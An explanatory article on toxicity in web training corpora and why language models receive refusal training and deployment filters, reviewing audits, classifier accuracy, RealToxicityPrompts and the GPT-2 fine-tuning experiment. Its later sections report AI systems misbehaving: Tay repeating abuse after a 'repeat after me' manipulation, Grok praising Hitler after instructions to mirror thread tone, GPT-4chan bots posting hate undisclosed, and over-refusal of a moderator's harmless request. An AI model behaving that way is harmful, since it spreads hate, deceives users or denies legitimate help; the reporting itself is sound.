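# Why newer language models are trained to refuse and fitted with safety filters, and how far toxic web text explains it

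## What are refusal training and safety filters, and when do they act?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most recent models decline some requests. A user who asks for an insult aimed at a minority, for example, usually gets a refusal or an offer of something else. Two safeguards can produce that outcome. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. A deployment filter is a separate classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) that checks requests or answers while the model is in use, and can block them or send them elsewhere.

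Earlier models came without refusal training. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested five of them, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and found that even harmless sentence openings could lead to abusive text. A common explanation for the later safeguards builds on such findings. It holds that the models learned from web text full of abuse, much of it from forums and social platforms, so developers had to restrain them afterwards. Knowing what happens between the web page and the chat product helps in judging that explanation. In the example used here, a crawler copies an abusive post about a minority from a public forum, and a user later asks a chat assistant for an insult aimed at the same minority.

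### From web pages to a training corpus

A developer first collects a very large amount of text, then discards most of it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for Beam, a current model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The company began with 245 billion raw web pages, some from commercial suppliers and some from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. The general English part then held about 101 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company cut that to 6.7 trillion by removing near-copies, applying simple rules and running a quality classifier. Adding code, scientific documents and other languages brought the final corpus to 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens because some of the text was repeated.

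Most of this pruning targets duplicates and low-quality text, and it would remove the forum post only by accident. Deduplication removes the extra copies but leaves one. A quality classifier may drop the post for being short or badly written, but fluent prose on an ugly subject is harder to classify. Reflection AI checked its classifier against a small set of deliberately difficult cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects.

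Data filtering for safety is a separate operation, in which the developer removes documents or passages because of what they contain. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a usual order of quality filtering, deduplication and then toxicity filtering, which uses word rules or classifiers. Reflection AI removed harmful content and personal information before pretraining. Filtering controls what the model can learn from, so if the filter catches the forum post, the post has no influence on the model. But the filter can't teach the model to decline when somebody asks for an insult, because it only removes text.

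### Why a base model imitates its corpus

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training repeats this process trillions of times.

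Suppose a certain opening appears a thousand times in the corpus and an abusive phrase follows it ten times. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the phrase a probability of 1 percent, matching how often it follows that opening in the corpus. Anyone who then draws continuations from the model at random will get the phrase about once in a hundred attempts, and has a 22 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 25. Real openings seldom repeat word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. The forum post therefore affects its predictions even for sentences that nobody on the forum wrote.

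The penalty doesn't depend on whether a text is kind, true or welcome. The same procedure teaches the model to write like the people who told the poster to stop, and like the moderator who quoted the forum's rules. A base model, which has gone through pretraining only, can continue text in all of these ways, and which is likely depends on the preceding words. To measure how often toxic continuations occur, Gehman and colleagues gave five base models the first halves of web sentences, drew 25 continuations of each, and scored the results with a classifier. When the opening was harmless, the probability of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, depending on the model. These figures reflect the worst of 25 attempts, so they are a poor guide to a typical answer, but anyone running a service that handles millions of requests has to care about rare answers too.

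### What post-training and deployment filters add

Post-training is the later stages of training, in which a developer turns a base model into one that follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on requests paired with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the procedure rewards the better ones. Refusal training is the part of post-training that deals with requests the model should decline. Reflection AI used both techniques for it.

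This changes which of the possible continuations the model gives, but it does not remove the forum post from the corpus. The model has to work out the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, so it answers some harmful requests and fails to help with some harmless ones. On Reflection AI's own tests, which include deliberate attempts to bypass the training, Beam declined or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

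A deployment filter acts last and does not change the model. It can check the request before the model receives it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. The developer can replace it without retraining anything, so it is the quickest safeguard to change. The developer of a closed model can put every request through a filter, but a person who downloads an open-weight model such as Beam decides whether to install one.

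The request for an insult would then go differently in three set-ups:

| Set-up | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | The model treats the request as text to continue. It may write the insult, add more requests as if completing a list, or produce an angry reply from an imaginary forum member. |
| Model with refusal training | The model recognises a kind of request that it has learned to decline, and writes a refusal or offers something else. If the training fails on this wording, the user gets the insult. |
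| Model behind a deployment filter | The filter may stop the request before the model receives it. If it checks answers, it may instead stop the insult after the model has written it. |

Many products could use the last two together, so that one catches what the other misses, but their errors can also add up. A forum moderator might paste the abusive post into the assistant and ask whether it breaks the rules. Because of the slurs, the model may decline this harmless request (an over-refusal), or the filter may block it. The base model wouldn't decline or block the request, but it might not answer the question either.

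### What a toxicity score measures

Almost everything known about abuse in training corpora comes from automatic scoring, because no team of people can read trillions of words. Most of the studies use the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter pretraining data in 29.

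Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition comes from comment moderation, so it fits the forum post well but doesn't cover calm, polite instructions for making a poison, however dangerous they are. Hartmann and colleagues add that the people who labelled Jigsaw's training examples could mark a comment as toxic either for being rude or for being likely to drive readers away, whereas the published definition requires both.

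For each text, the service returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a reader would call the text toxic. A score of 0.7 therefore indicates a higher probability than 0.5, but not necessarily worse abuse. A crude "you idiot" can score above a veiled threat because it is easier to recognize as toxic. Perspective offers a separate score for severe toxicity.

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the score. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) says a score of 0.7 means that seven people in ten would find the comment toxic. Gehman and colleagues also read the score as a probability, since Jigsaw had calibrated it, and they counted a text as toxic above 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, unlike any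 real corpus. If the scores are right for that collection, and the classifier otherwise behaves the same way on a corpus where one text in twenty is toxic, a text scored 0.7 has only about an 11 percent chance of being toxic, and a text scored 0.5 has a 5 percent chance. These figures come from Bayes' rule, which here combines the score with how common toxic texts are in the corpus. A higher score still means a text is more likely to be toxic under either reading, but the share of a corpus above 0.5 is not necessarily the share that people would call toxic.

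However, Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgement, and the two agreed on 88 percent of 100 web documents and 80 percent of 100 GPT-2 texts. The sample is small, and three of the paper's own authors judged it, but the result suggests that the scores are good enough for rough comparisons and somewhat less accurate on machine-written text than on human-written text.

Perspective has other defects that bear more directly on the example. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so abuse further down a long page would go unnoticed. Jigsaw's own early tests showed that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence named an identity. A harmless post by a member of the minority could therefore be scored like the abusive post about it. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without fixed version numbers. *On the Challenges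 of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the unchanged sentence openings from Gehman and colleagues, and about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic while 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues put the net fall in toxic openings at 49 percent, so two studies that used Perspective in different years may not be comparable.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, with no new applications after February and no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that some comparison with older work will remain possible. The alternatives they discuss include OpenAI's moderation service and two open-weight classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. None is a direct replacement, because each uses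 its own categories or a policy that the user writes.

### The explanation under test

The common explanation is that the web is toxic and models absorb that toxicity, so safeguards are needed. Gehman and colleagues made all three claims in one paper, though any one of them could be false even if the others were true. They found toxic text in the web corpora used to train GPT-2 and similar models, concluded that models acquire toxicity from their pretraining data, and called steering after pretraining crucial.

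Assessing the claim that the web is toxic requires knowing how much of it is toxic, by which measure, and whether the abusive text remains in the training corpus. Beam's developers discarded more than nine tenths of their general English text before training, so the raw web alone is a poor guide to the model's training data.

Testing whether models absorb the abuse in their training text requires comparing models trained on different text. In an early comparison, a model called CTRL, set to write in the style of Wikipedia, produced less toxic text than the other models when it had no opening to continue. Given harmless openings from web pages, however, it was almost as likely as GPT-2 to produce something toxic within 25 attempts (0.44 against 0.47). Gehman and colleagues took this as a sign that the opening matters as well as the corpus, and they described the model as trained on Wikipedia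 alone. But by their own account, the Wikipedia style came from a control token, a marker placed before the text, and the same CTRL model had also trained on general web pages, so the result doesn't show that a clean corpus fails to help.

Even if both claims are true, developers might not need refusal training or deployment filters. They could instead remove the toxic text before training, if that works without serious drawbacks. Safeguards might also be needed for a different reason, since a model that had never read an abusive post might still politely explain how to make a poison.

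## How much of the web text used for training is toxic?

The claim that training text is toxic goes back largely to a 2020 audit, in which Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective over two collections of about 8 million web documents each. OpenAI built WebText to train GPT-2, and outside researchers built OpenWebText as an open replica. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to 4.3 percent of the documents in WebText and 2.1 percent of those in OpenWebText.

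### Pages linked from Reddit

The figures for both corpora describe web pages that Reddit users linked to, not Reddit posts. The builders collected the links and downloaded the pages. For OpenWebText, the post had to have a popularity score of at least 3, and the page had to be in English and longer than 128 tokens. The sites that supplied the most pages are nearly all news sites. The corpus would therefore exclude an abusive Reddit comment but could include an abusive article if enough Reddit users liked the link.

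About 344,000 of WebText's 8 million documents, or 4.3 percent, are toxic. The replica's 2.1 percent is about 168,000 documents. Gehman and colleagues compare their results with an earlier estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of online content is abusive, and suggest that the corpora merely reflect the natural rate. That explanation fits the replica better than WebText, which is above the range even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit's individual communities).

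The difference between the two corpora is hard to explain. They cover different periods and share only about 29 percent of their documents, so WebText may contain more toxic pages. But Perspective also scores text for seven other qualities, including threats, insults and flirtation, and the flagged share of WebText is between 4.1 and 5.0 percent on all eight scores. In OpenWebText the share ranges from 1.4 to 7.9 percent. WebText's shares may be so similar because one group of documents is flagged on every score, in which case the 4.3 percent toxicity figure would partly reflect something other than abusive writing.

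The audit also traced where people had shared the links. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3 percent, came from links posted on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted to people who ask for access). At least 63,000 of the documents that appear in both corpora also came from such links. These include pages shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined political community, and r/WhiteRights, a banned one. Documents from such communities were toxic more often than the rest, but most of them may still be harmless, because people on hateful forums also share ordinary news stories. The 212,000 documents outnumber all the toxic documents in the replica, so at least 44,000 of them must have scored below 0.5.

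### Does "forum" predict toxicity?

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used Perspective to measure toxicity in a corpus of 339 billion tokens that NVIDIA had assembled from 15 datasets. They split the documents into 2,000-token pieces and scored each one. Of these pieces, 4.14 percent scored above 0.5 and 73.6 percent scored below 0.2.

Individual sources varied widely around that average. BookCorpus2, a collection of books, was the most toxic, with 18 percent of its pieces scoring 0.5 or above. Stories, a set of story-like web pages, was second with 11 percent. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, had less than 1 percent, as did Wikipedia and the scientific papers on arXiv.

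Fiction scores high because novels contain quarrels, swearing and sex, and Perspective can't distinguish a villain's speech from a real attack on a reader. Gehman and colleagues checked 100,000 sentences from the books OpenAI used to train GPT-1, and the classifier flagged 9.1 percent as toxic. The two examples they print are a character shouting insults and a narrator describing a rapist.

Toxic text also appears in print that predates the web. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate about 2 million samples of public-domain books and newspapers in nine languages, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. The model rated each sample from 0 to 3 on five problems, such as racial bias and violence. Between 0 and 3 percent of the texts in each dataset got the top rating, which covers open promotion of hatred and calls for violence. The scale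 differs from Perspective's, so the two sets of results can't be ranked against each other.

Toxic text therefore seems to come from particular communities and kinds of writing more than from forums in general. Gehman and colleagues also found that less reliable news sites had a larger share of toxic pages, although the correlation was moderate (−0.35). Their figures for banned subreddits describe the linked pages rather than the posts. Stack Exchange, the only forum that Prabhumoye and colleagues scored as a separate source, is unusually orderly. A general discussion board could have a much higher rate of toxic text, and a board that exists to harass people almost certainly would.

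### Newer audits of larger corpora

Developers now train on far more text than OpenAI used for GPT-2, and most of it comes from Common Crawl rather than from pages linked on Reddit. C4, a widely used corpus of about 365 million documents, was made from Common Crawl by Google researchers, who deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. FineWeb is a more recent corpus, also filtered from Common Crawl.

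Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, took a million pages from each of the three. Instead of Perspective they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with detailed written instructions. The model sorted each page as safe, topical or toxic under five headings. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, as an encyclopedia article on the history of riots does. A toxic page promotes the harm or helps people to do it. The percentages are shares of all pages:

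| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| **Toxic, all headings** | **4.1** | **2.1** | **3.9** |
| Topical, all headings | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

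The total for Common Crawl is close to WebText's 4.3 percent only by coincidence, because the two audits counted different things. More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual. In each of the three corpora, only 0.2 or 0.3 percent of pages promote hatred or violence, which is what most people have in mind when they blame abusive web text. Some abuse is counted in other categories, such as a Reddit thread insulting conservatives that is classed as ideological harm, but hate and ideological harm together make up less than 1 percent of pages. This audit has no category for ordinary rudeness, so it doesn't measure how common that is.

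The FineWeb column covers a corpus that has already been filtered, yet its total is almost the same as raw Common Crawl's. The share of sexual content fell by more than half, but self-harm content rose from 0.9 to 1.6 percent, and the share of pages that merely discuss harmful subjects tripled. Mendu and colleagues point out that quality filters remove many shopping pages and leave proportionally more news and health pages. Since most shopping pages are harmless, removing them raises the share of everything else.

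All of these figures are for English. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Chinese snapshots of Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026. They found widely varying amounts of pollution in many of the corpora, and the pollution in the snapshots changed over time. Pollution isn't the same measure as toxicity, so these results don't give a Chinese counterpart to the 4.1 percent, but they suggest that a figure for one language or year may not hold for another.

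### How the counting rule changes the answer

The largest disagreements come from the rule for counting a document as toxic. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, applied two rules to ten corpora. Under the first, a document is toxic if a classifier flags any one of its sentences. Under the second, it is toxic if it contains any term from a list of possibly offensive words. Their results for three corpora appear below beside the figures from the other audits, again in percent:

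| Corpus | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | Any sentence flagged | Any listed word | GPT-4o judges the page toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 2.1 | 16.5 | 13.8 | – |
| C4 | – | 5.75 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | – | 9.6 | 17.0 | – |

OpenWebText is nearly eight times as toxic under the any-sentence rule as under Perspective's document score. Scientific papers are the most toxic of the ten corpora when measured by the word list.

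Much of this is due to document length. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand. If the errors are independent, a harmless document of *n* sentences has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of containing at least one false alarm, which is about 1 percent for a page of 10 sentences and 18 percent for a paper of 200. The median document in peS2o has about 4,600 tokens, compared with about 230 in C4, so a rule that flags a document for any single hit will make scientific papers look toxic even if they contain nothing toxic.

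C4 already excludes pages containing words on one list, so a second word list finds almost nothing, yet the sentence classifier still flags 5.75 percent of the documents. Either the first list missed a good deal of toxic text that avoids its words, or the classifier raises many false alarms, and probably both are true. The two percentages alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

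A document's score can also be too low because of Perspective's 501-character limit. The median OpenWebText document has 3,185 characters, so if the limit applied in 2020, the score covered about a sixth of a typical document. The same limit would have covered about a twentieth of each 2,000-token piece in the NVIDIA audit. Both audits would then have missed abuse later in the text, including in the comments under an article.

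### How accurate are the classifiers?

The 88 percent agreement that Gehman and colleagues found with human readers is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only two documents in a hundred are toxic, a tool that labelled every document harmless would agree with careful readers 98 percent of the time. The 0.83 correlation between the readers' judgements and the scores is more informative, since a tool that gave every document the same score couldn't achieve it.

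Two other measures are more useful for rare content. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the tool flags. If a tool flags a share *F* of a corpus, the true share is *F* × precision ÷ recall. Mendu and colleagues had two experienced specialists label 491 web pages, and tested several tools on them:

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
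|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the written instructions | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Perspective, highest score of any 500-character passage | 0.80 | 0.51 |

On this test, Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages. Many of those pages concern fraud, drugs or dieting, which fall outside its definition of toxicity. At the error rates from this test, a corpus where Perspective flags 4.3 percent of pages would be 6.7 percent toxic by the test's wider definition.

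However, this test set had a far higher share of toxic pages than the web does, which raises precision. If few pages fell under two headings, roughly a third of the 491 were toxic, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the rest. On ordinary web pages, it flagged 2 to 4 percent in total, including correct flags, so the harmless pages in the test must have been unusually hard to classify. The test therefore can't show what proportion of the flags on ordinary pages were false.

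Hate and violence was among the harder headings to classify, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61. GPT-4o often confused pages that report a hateful statement with pages that endorse one. Even if every flag was right and the tool missed four in ten of the pages that belong under this heading, as it did in the test, the true share in C4 and FineWeb would still be low, at about 0.5 percent.

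#### False alarms

These tools flag some kinds of harmless text more often than others. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective's scores rose with the likelihood that a passage was in African American English, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.21 in two sets of web text. These correlations are weak, but earlier studies had found the same bias. When Arnett and colleagues tested historical documents with a classifier trained on modern web text, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters or with words such as "army" and "fear". In one newspaper collection, a common obscene-word list would have flagged many uses of "bitch", all of which referred to dogs or other animals.

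In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters that developers use on training text, using English sentences that mention gender or regional origin from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Among the sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people (whose gender matches their sex at birth). A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5 percent) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7 percent). So the bias depends on the filter, and swapping one for another may only change which groups it affects.

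Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter had flagged. This is the strongest evidence that audits overcount, but the percentage can't be applied to all flagged web text, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed. They also asked the students whether they would remove each sentence, and the students may have kept some that they found offensive. The two students disagreed with each other on 15 percent of the answers.

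#### Hostile text without rude words

Abuse that filters miss is harder to count, because somebody has to find it first. A classifier trained on rude comments may miss an article that calmly argues that a minority should lose the vote, because the article may contain no insults. In the same 2026 audit, 2,948 sentences passed all four filters, although MD-Judge, a newer language model trained to recognise unsafe text, flagged them as toxic or demeaning to a group. Some of those flags will be wrong too, since the students would also have kept 91.3 percent of what MD-Judge and two similar models flagged.

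### How strong a word is "much"?

These errors bias the estimates in opposite directions, and no audit measures both well enough to correct for them, so a figure such as 4.3 percent is only a rough guide. Toxic pages are still numerous, though they make up a small proportion of the web. On Mendu and colleagues' percentages, C4 would contain about 7.7 million toxic pages, of which about 1.1 million promote hatred or violence. The larger shares, such as 16.5 percent, come from rules that count a whole document as toxic because of one sentence or one word, or from particular sources such as fiction. For English web pages as a whole, the evidence supports a figure of a few percent for harmful content of all kinds and well under 1 percent for the promotion of hatred and violence.

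## Does toxic training text make a model produce toxic text?

A few percent of harmful pages in a training corpus could affect a model a great deal or hardly at all. The best-known test of this effect is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published with their audit of web text.

### How the test works

Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They gave a model the first half of each sentence as an opening, which averaged 13 tokens, and had it write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. Perspective then scored the toxicity of each continuation without the opening. The main result is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

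About 22,000 of the openings are toxic, and the other 78,000 count as harmless. In 2020 the result for harmless openings was 0.47 for GPT-2 and 0.50 for GPT-3. For toxic openings it was 0.87 for GPT-2 and 0.86 for GPT-3.

Many of the harmless openings come from toxic sentences. Half of the full sentences were toxic by design, but only 22,000 openings were, so at least 28,000 of the harmless openings, more than a third, are the first halves of sentences that Perspective flagged as a whole. A model that predicts web text well should sometimes continue these sentences as their writers did. Gehman and colleagues also found 1,225 openings that led all five models to write something scoring 0.9 or higher. Most were either already toxic or stopped at a suggestive point, such as just after an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". The test therefore makes models look more toxic than a random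 sample of ordinary writing would.

### From 25 attempts to one answer

GPT-2's result of 0.47 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, not the share of all continuations that are toxic. If each continuation has the same probability *q* of being toxic, that chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁵. A result of 0.47 then gives a *q* of about 2.5 percent, and GPT-3's 0.50 gives about 2.7 percent.

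Those percentages are minimums, because some openings are riskier than others. Suppose half the openings had a rate of 10 percent and the other half zero. The average rate would be 5 percent, but the test would still give 0.46, almost the same as before, because further toxic continuations of a risky opening add nothing to the result after the first few.

HELM, a benchmark that compares many models, avoids this problem by reporting the share of all continuations that are toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored HELM's stored results in 2023. The models whose ranking changed most included five from OpenAI, with toxic shares of 8 to 10 percent, and two from Cohere, with 1.8 percent. These figures can't confirm the 2.5 percent, because HELM includes toxic openings and uses different settings, but they are also far below one half.

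GPT-2 also generated text without an opening to continue. Every attempt then started from the same point, so the formula applies without the complication that some openings are riskier than others. The chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts was 0.33, or about 1.6 percent per attempt. That is lower than the 4.3 percent of documents in GPT-2's training corpus that were toxic, although a 20-token snippet has less room for abuse than a whole page. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) likewise reports that DeepMind's base model Gopher did not amplify the toxicity of its training data when it had no opening to continue.

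### Changing only the training text

The 2020 comparison of five models provides weak evidence that training text matters. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, had the highest toxicity result for harmless openings (0.60), and its corpus also had a high share of toxic sentences. But the models differ in size and many other ways, so their training text may not be the reason.

Gehman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a single model. They took the smallest version of GPT-2 and continued its pretraining on about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText. One copy received documents from the least toxic 2 percent of the corpus, with an average score of 0.02. Another received the same number from the most toxic 2 percent, with an average of 0.59. Both copies went through their documents three times with the same settings, and none of the documents supplied openings for the test. The figures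 below are the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25:

| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

With no opening, the rate of toxic output per attempt was about 0.4 percent after training on non-toxic text and 10 percent after training on toxic text, more than 25 times as high. The two copies differed only in their training documents, so the documents must have caused the difference. Damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because both copies predicted ordinary web text about equally well, and almost as well as the original. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Gehman and colleagues trained a third copy on randomly chosen documents, each labelled toxic or non-toxic.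 When they asked that copy for non-toxic text, it scored 0.43 on harmless openings, close to the original.

The measurement has a weakness, however, because Perspective both chose the documents and graded the output. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this circular use because it rewards the classifier's errors instead of exposing them. For example, if Perspective wrongly flags sentences that mention gay people, training on the documents it rates least toxic will teach a model to mention gay people less, and the model's score will improve. This could explain part of the fall from 0.47 to 0.22. It is unlikely to explain most of the rise to 0.77, since documents with an average score near 0.6 contain plenty of real insults. The score also reflects more than swearwords. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanity and slurs, its result for harmless openings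 only fell from 0.47 to 0.42.

The experiment also used extreme material. No developer trains a general model only on the most toxic 2 percent of a corpus, so the table shows the direction of the effect better than its size in practice. Because both copies began as the ordinary GPT-2, the experiment can't show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on toxic text. Testing that requires pretraining models from scratch on different corpora, which other researchers have since done.

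### The opening matters as well

The copy trained on non-toxic text still produced something toxic for 22 percent of harmless openings and 58 percent of toxic ones. The original GPT-2 did so for 47 percent of harmless openings, so the copy was more likely to produce toxic text after a toxic opening than the original was after a harmless one.

A harmless opening can also make a model's output less toxic. The copy trained on toxic text was less toxic when it continued a harmless opening (0.77) than when it started without one (0.93), presumably because the opening led it to write ordinary prose. Both results are what one would expect from a base model, which continues a text in the same style.

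The same reasoning helps explain the odd result for CTRL, which reached 0.44 on harmless openings even when set to write in the style of Wikipedia. CTRL was also trained on general web pages, and a dozen words of web prose were apparently enough to outweigh the Wikipedia marker, so a polite default style gives weak protection.

In the Gopher study, larger models continued toxic openings with more toxic text than smaller models did, although the effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models may follow the opening more closely because they are better at predicting how web text continues, including abusive text.

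### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan is the extreme case of training on toxic text. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, further trained GPT-J, an open base model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. According to *Automated Trolling*, a case study from the University of Pittsburgh, the dataset contained more than 134 million posts. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), the paper that released the dataset, found that 37 percent of the posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. In OpenWebText, only 2.1 percent of documents scored that high.

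The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, reported that the resulting model wrote many kinds of hate speech. Kilcher called the model "the most horrible model on the internet". He then let bots running it post on /pol/ without telling anyone. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Users eventually realized they were dealing with a bot, mainly because it posted so often, which suggests that the content of its posts fitted in fairly well.

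Kilcher ran the model through a set of standard benchmarks and highlighted its result on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3, but The Gradient explains why this is misleading. All three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so a model that had forgotten some misconceptions and answered more randomly would score higher. TruthfulQA also measures truthfulness rather than toxicity, so it doesn't show how much more toxic GPT-4chan was than the model it came from. GPT-4chan is a vivid demonstration, but the GPT-2 experiment is still the better measurement of how toxic training text affects a model's output.

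#### The dispute over its release

Kilcher also put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment on 4chan's users. One participant in the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page proposed controlling access as is done for medical data, where some applicants must first pass a course in research ethics. Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled it, but copies were already circulating. Hundreds of researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment. Percy Liang and Rob Reich, both of Stanford University, led the statement, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*.

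Kilcher argued that nobody could name a concrete harm from GPT-4chan that GPT-2, GPT-J or even a simple list of swearwords couldn't also have caused. Some of his supporters added that such models are useful for illustration and research. The Gradient accepts that GPT-4chan could help people build better hate-speech detectors, but argues that Kilcher could have given it to researchers on request, as he did with his records of the bots' conversations. A ready-made model also saves work for anyone who wants to build a harassment bot.

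The critics have the better argument about the release, because making abuse easier to produce is harmful even if it was already possible. But Kilcher's point matters for the question of training data. GPT-J had already been trained on some abusive text and could write hateful posts if somebody gave it a suitable opening. Training on /pol/ made such posts the model's normal output.

### When the toxic text arrives later

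Toxic text can also reach a model after training, through its input. A chat model's input includes the user's message and usually a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. On a social network it may also include other people's posts. An abusive passage in any of these works like a toxic opening. The model can repeat it or continue in the same tone without any change to its training data.

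#### Tay

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of a machine corrupted by the internet. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and it soon began posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. In the company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft executive Peter Lee blamed an attack that exploited a weakness in the system and accepted responsibility for failing to foresee it.

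He didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both echoed their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. If Tay merely echoed them, the incident isn't evidence of what training does to a model. If it also learned from them, it is a case of toxic training text, but the text came from people deliberately attacking a running system. Neither version supports the idea that Tay had absorbed abuse from web pages before its release. Tay also predates today's large language models, most of which don't change their weights during a conversation.

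#### Grok

The second well-known incident involved a modern model, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI took it offline that evening.

xAI blamed an update from the previous night that had brought old instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation. xAI said it had run experiments, including ablations (removing parts of a system to see what changes), and had traced the problem to a few lines. One told Grok to speak plainly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According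 to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have declined. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. If xAI reported its experiments accurately, a few sentences of instructions were enough to change the same model's behavior. This would be good evidence that a chat model's input can undo much of its post-training.

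It wouldn't show that the training data played no part. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitism had to come either from posts in the thread or from what the model had learned earlier. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, and the idea that Grok was echoing other people explains those replies less well. A model also needs to know some antisemitic tropes to extend them, although it could have learned them from history books as easily as from hateful forums.

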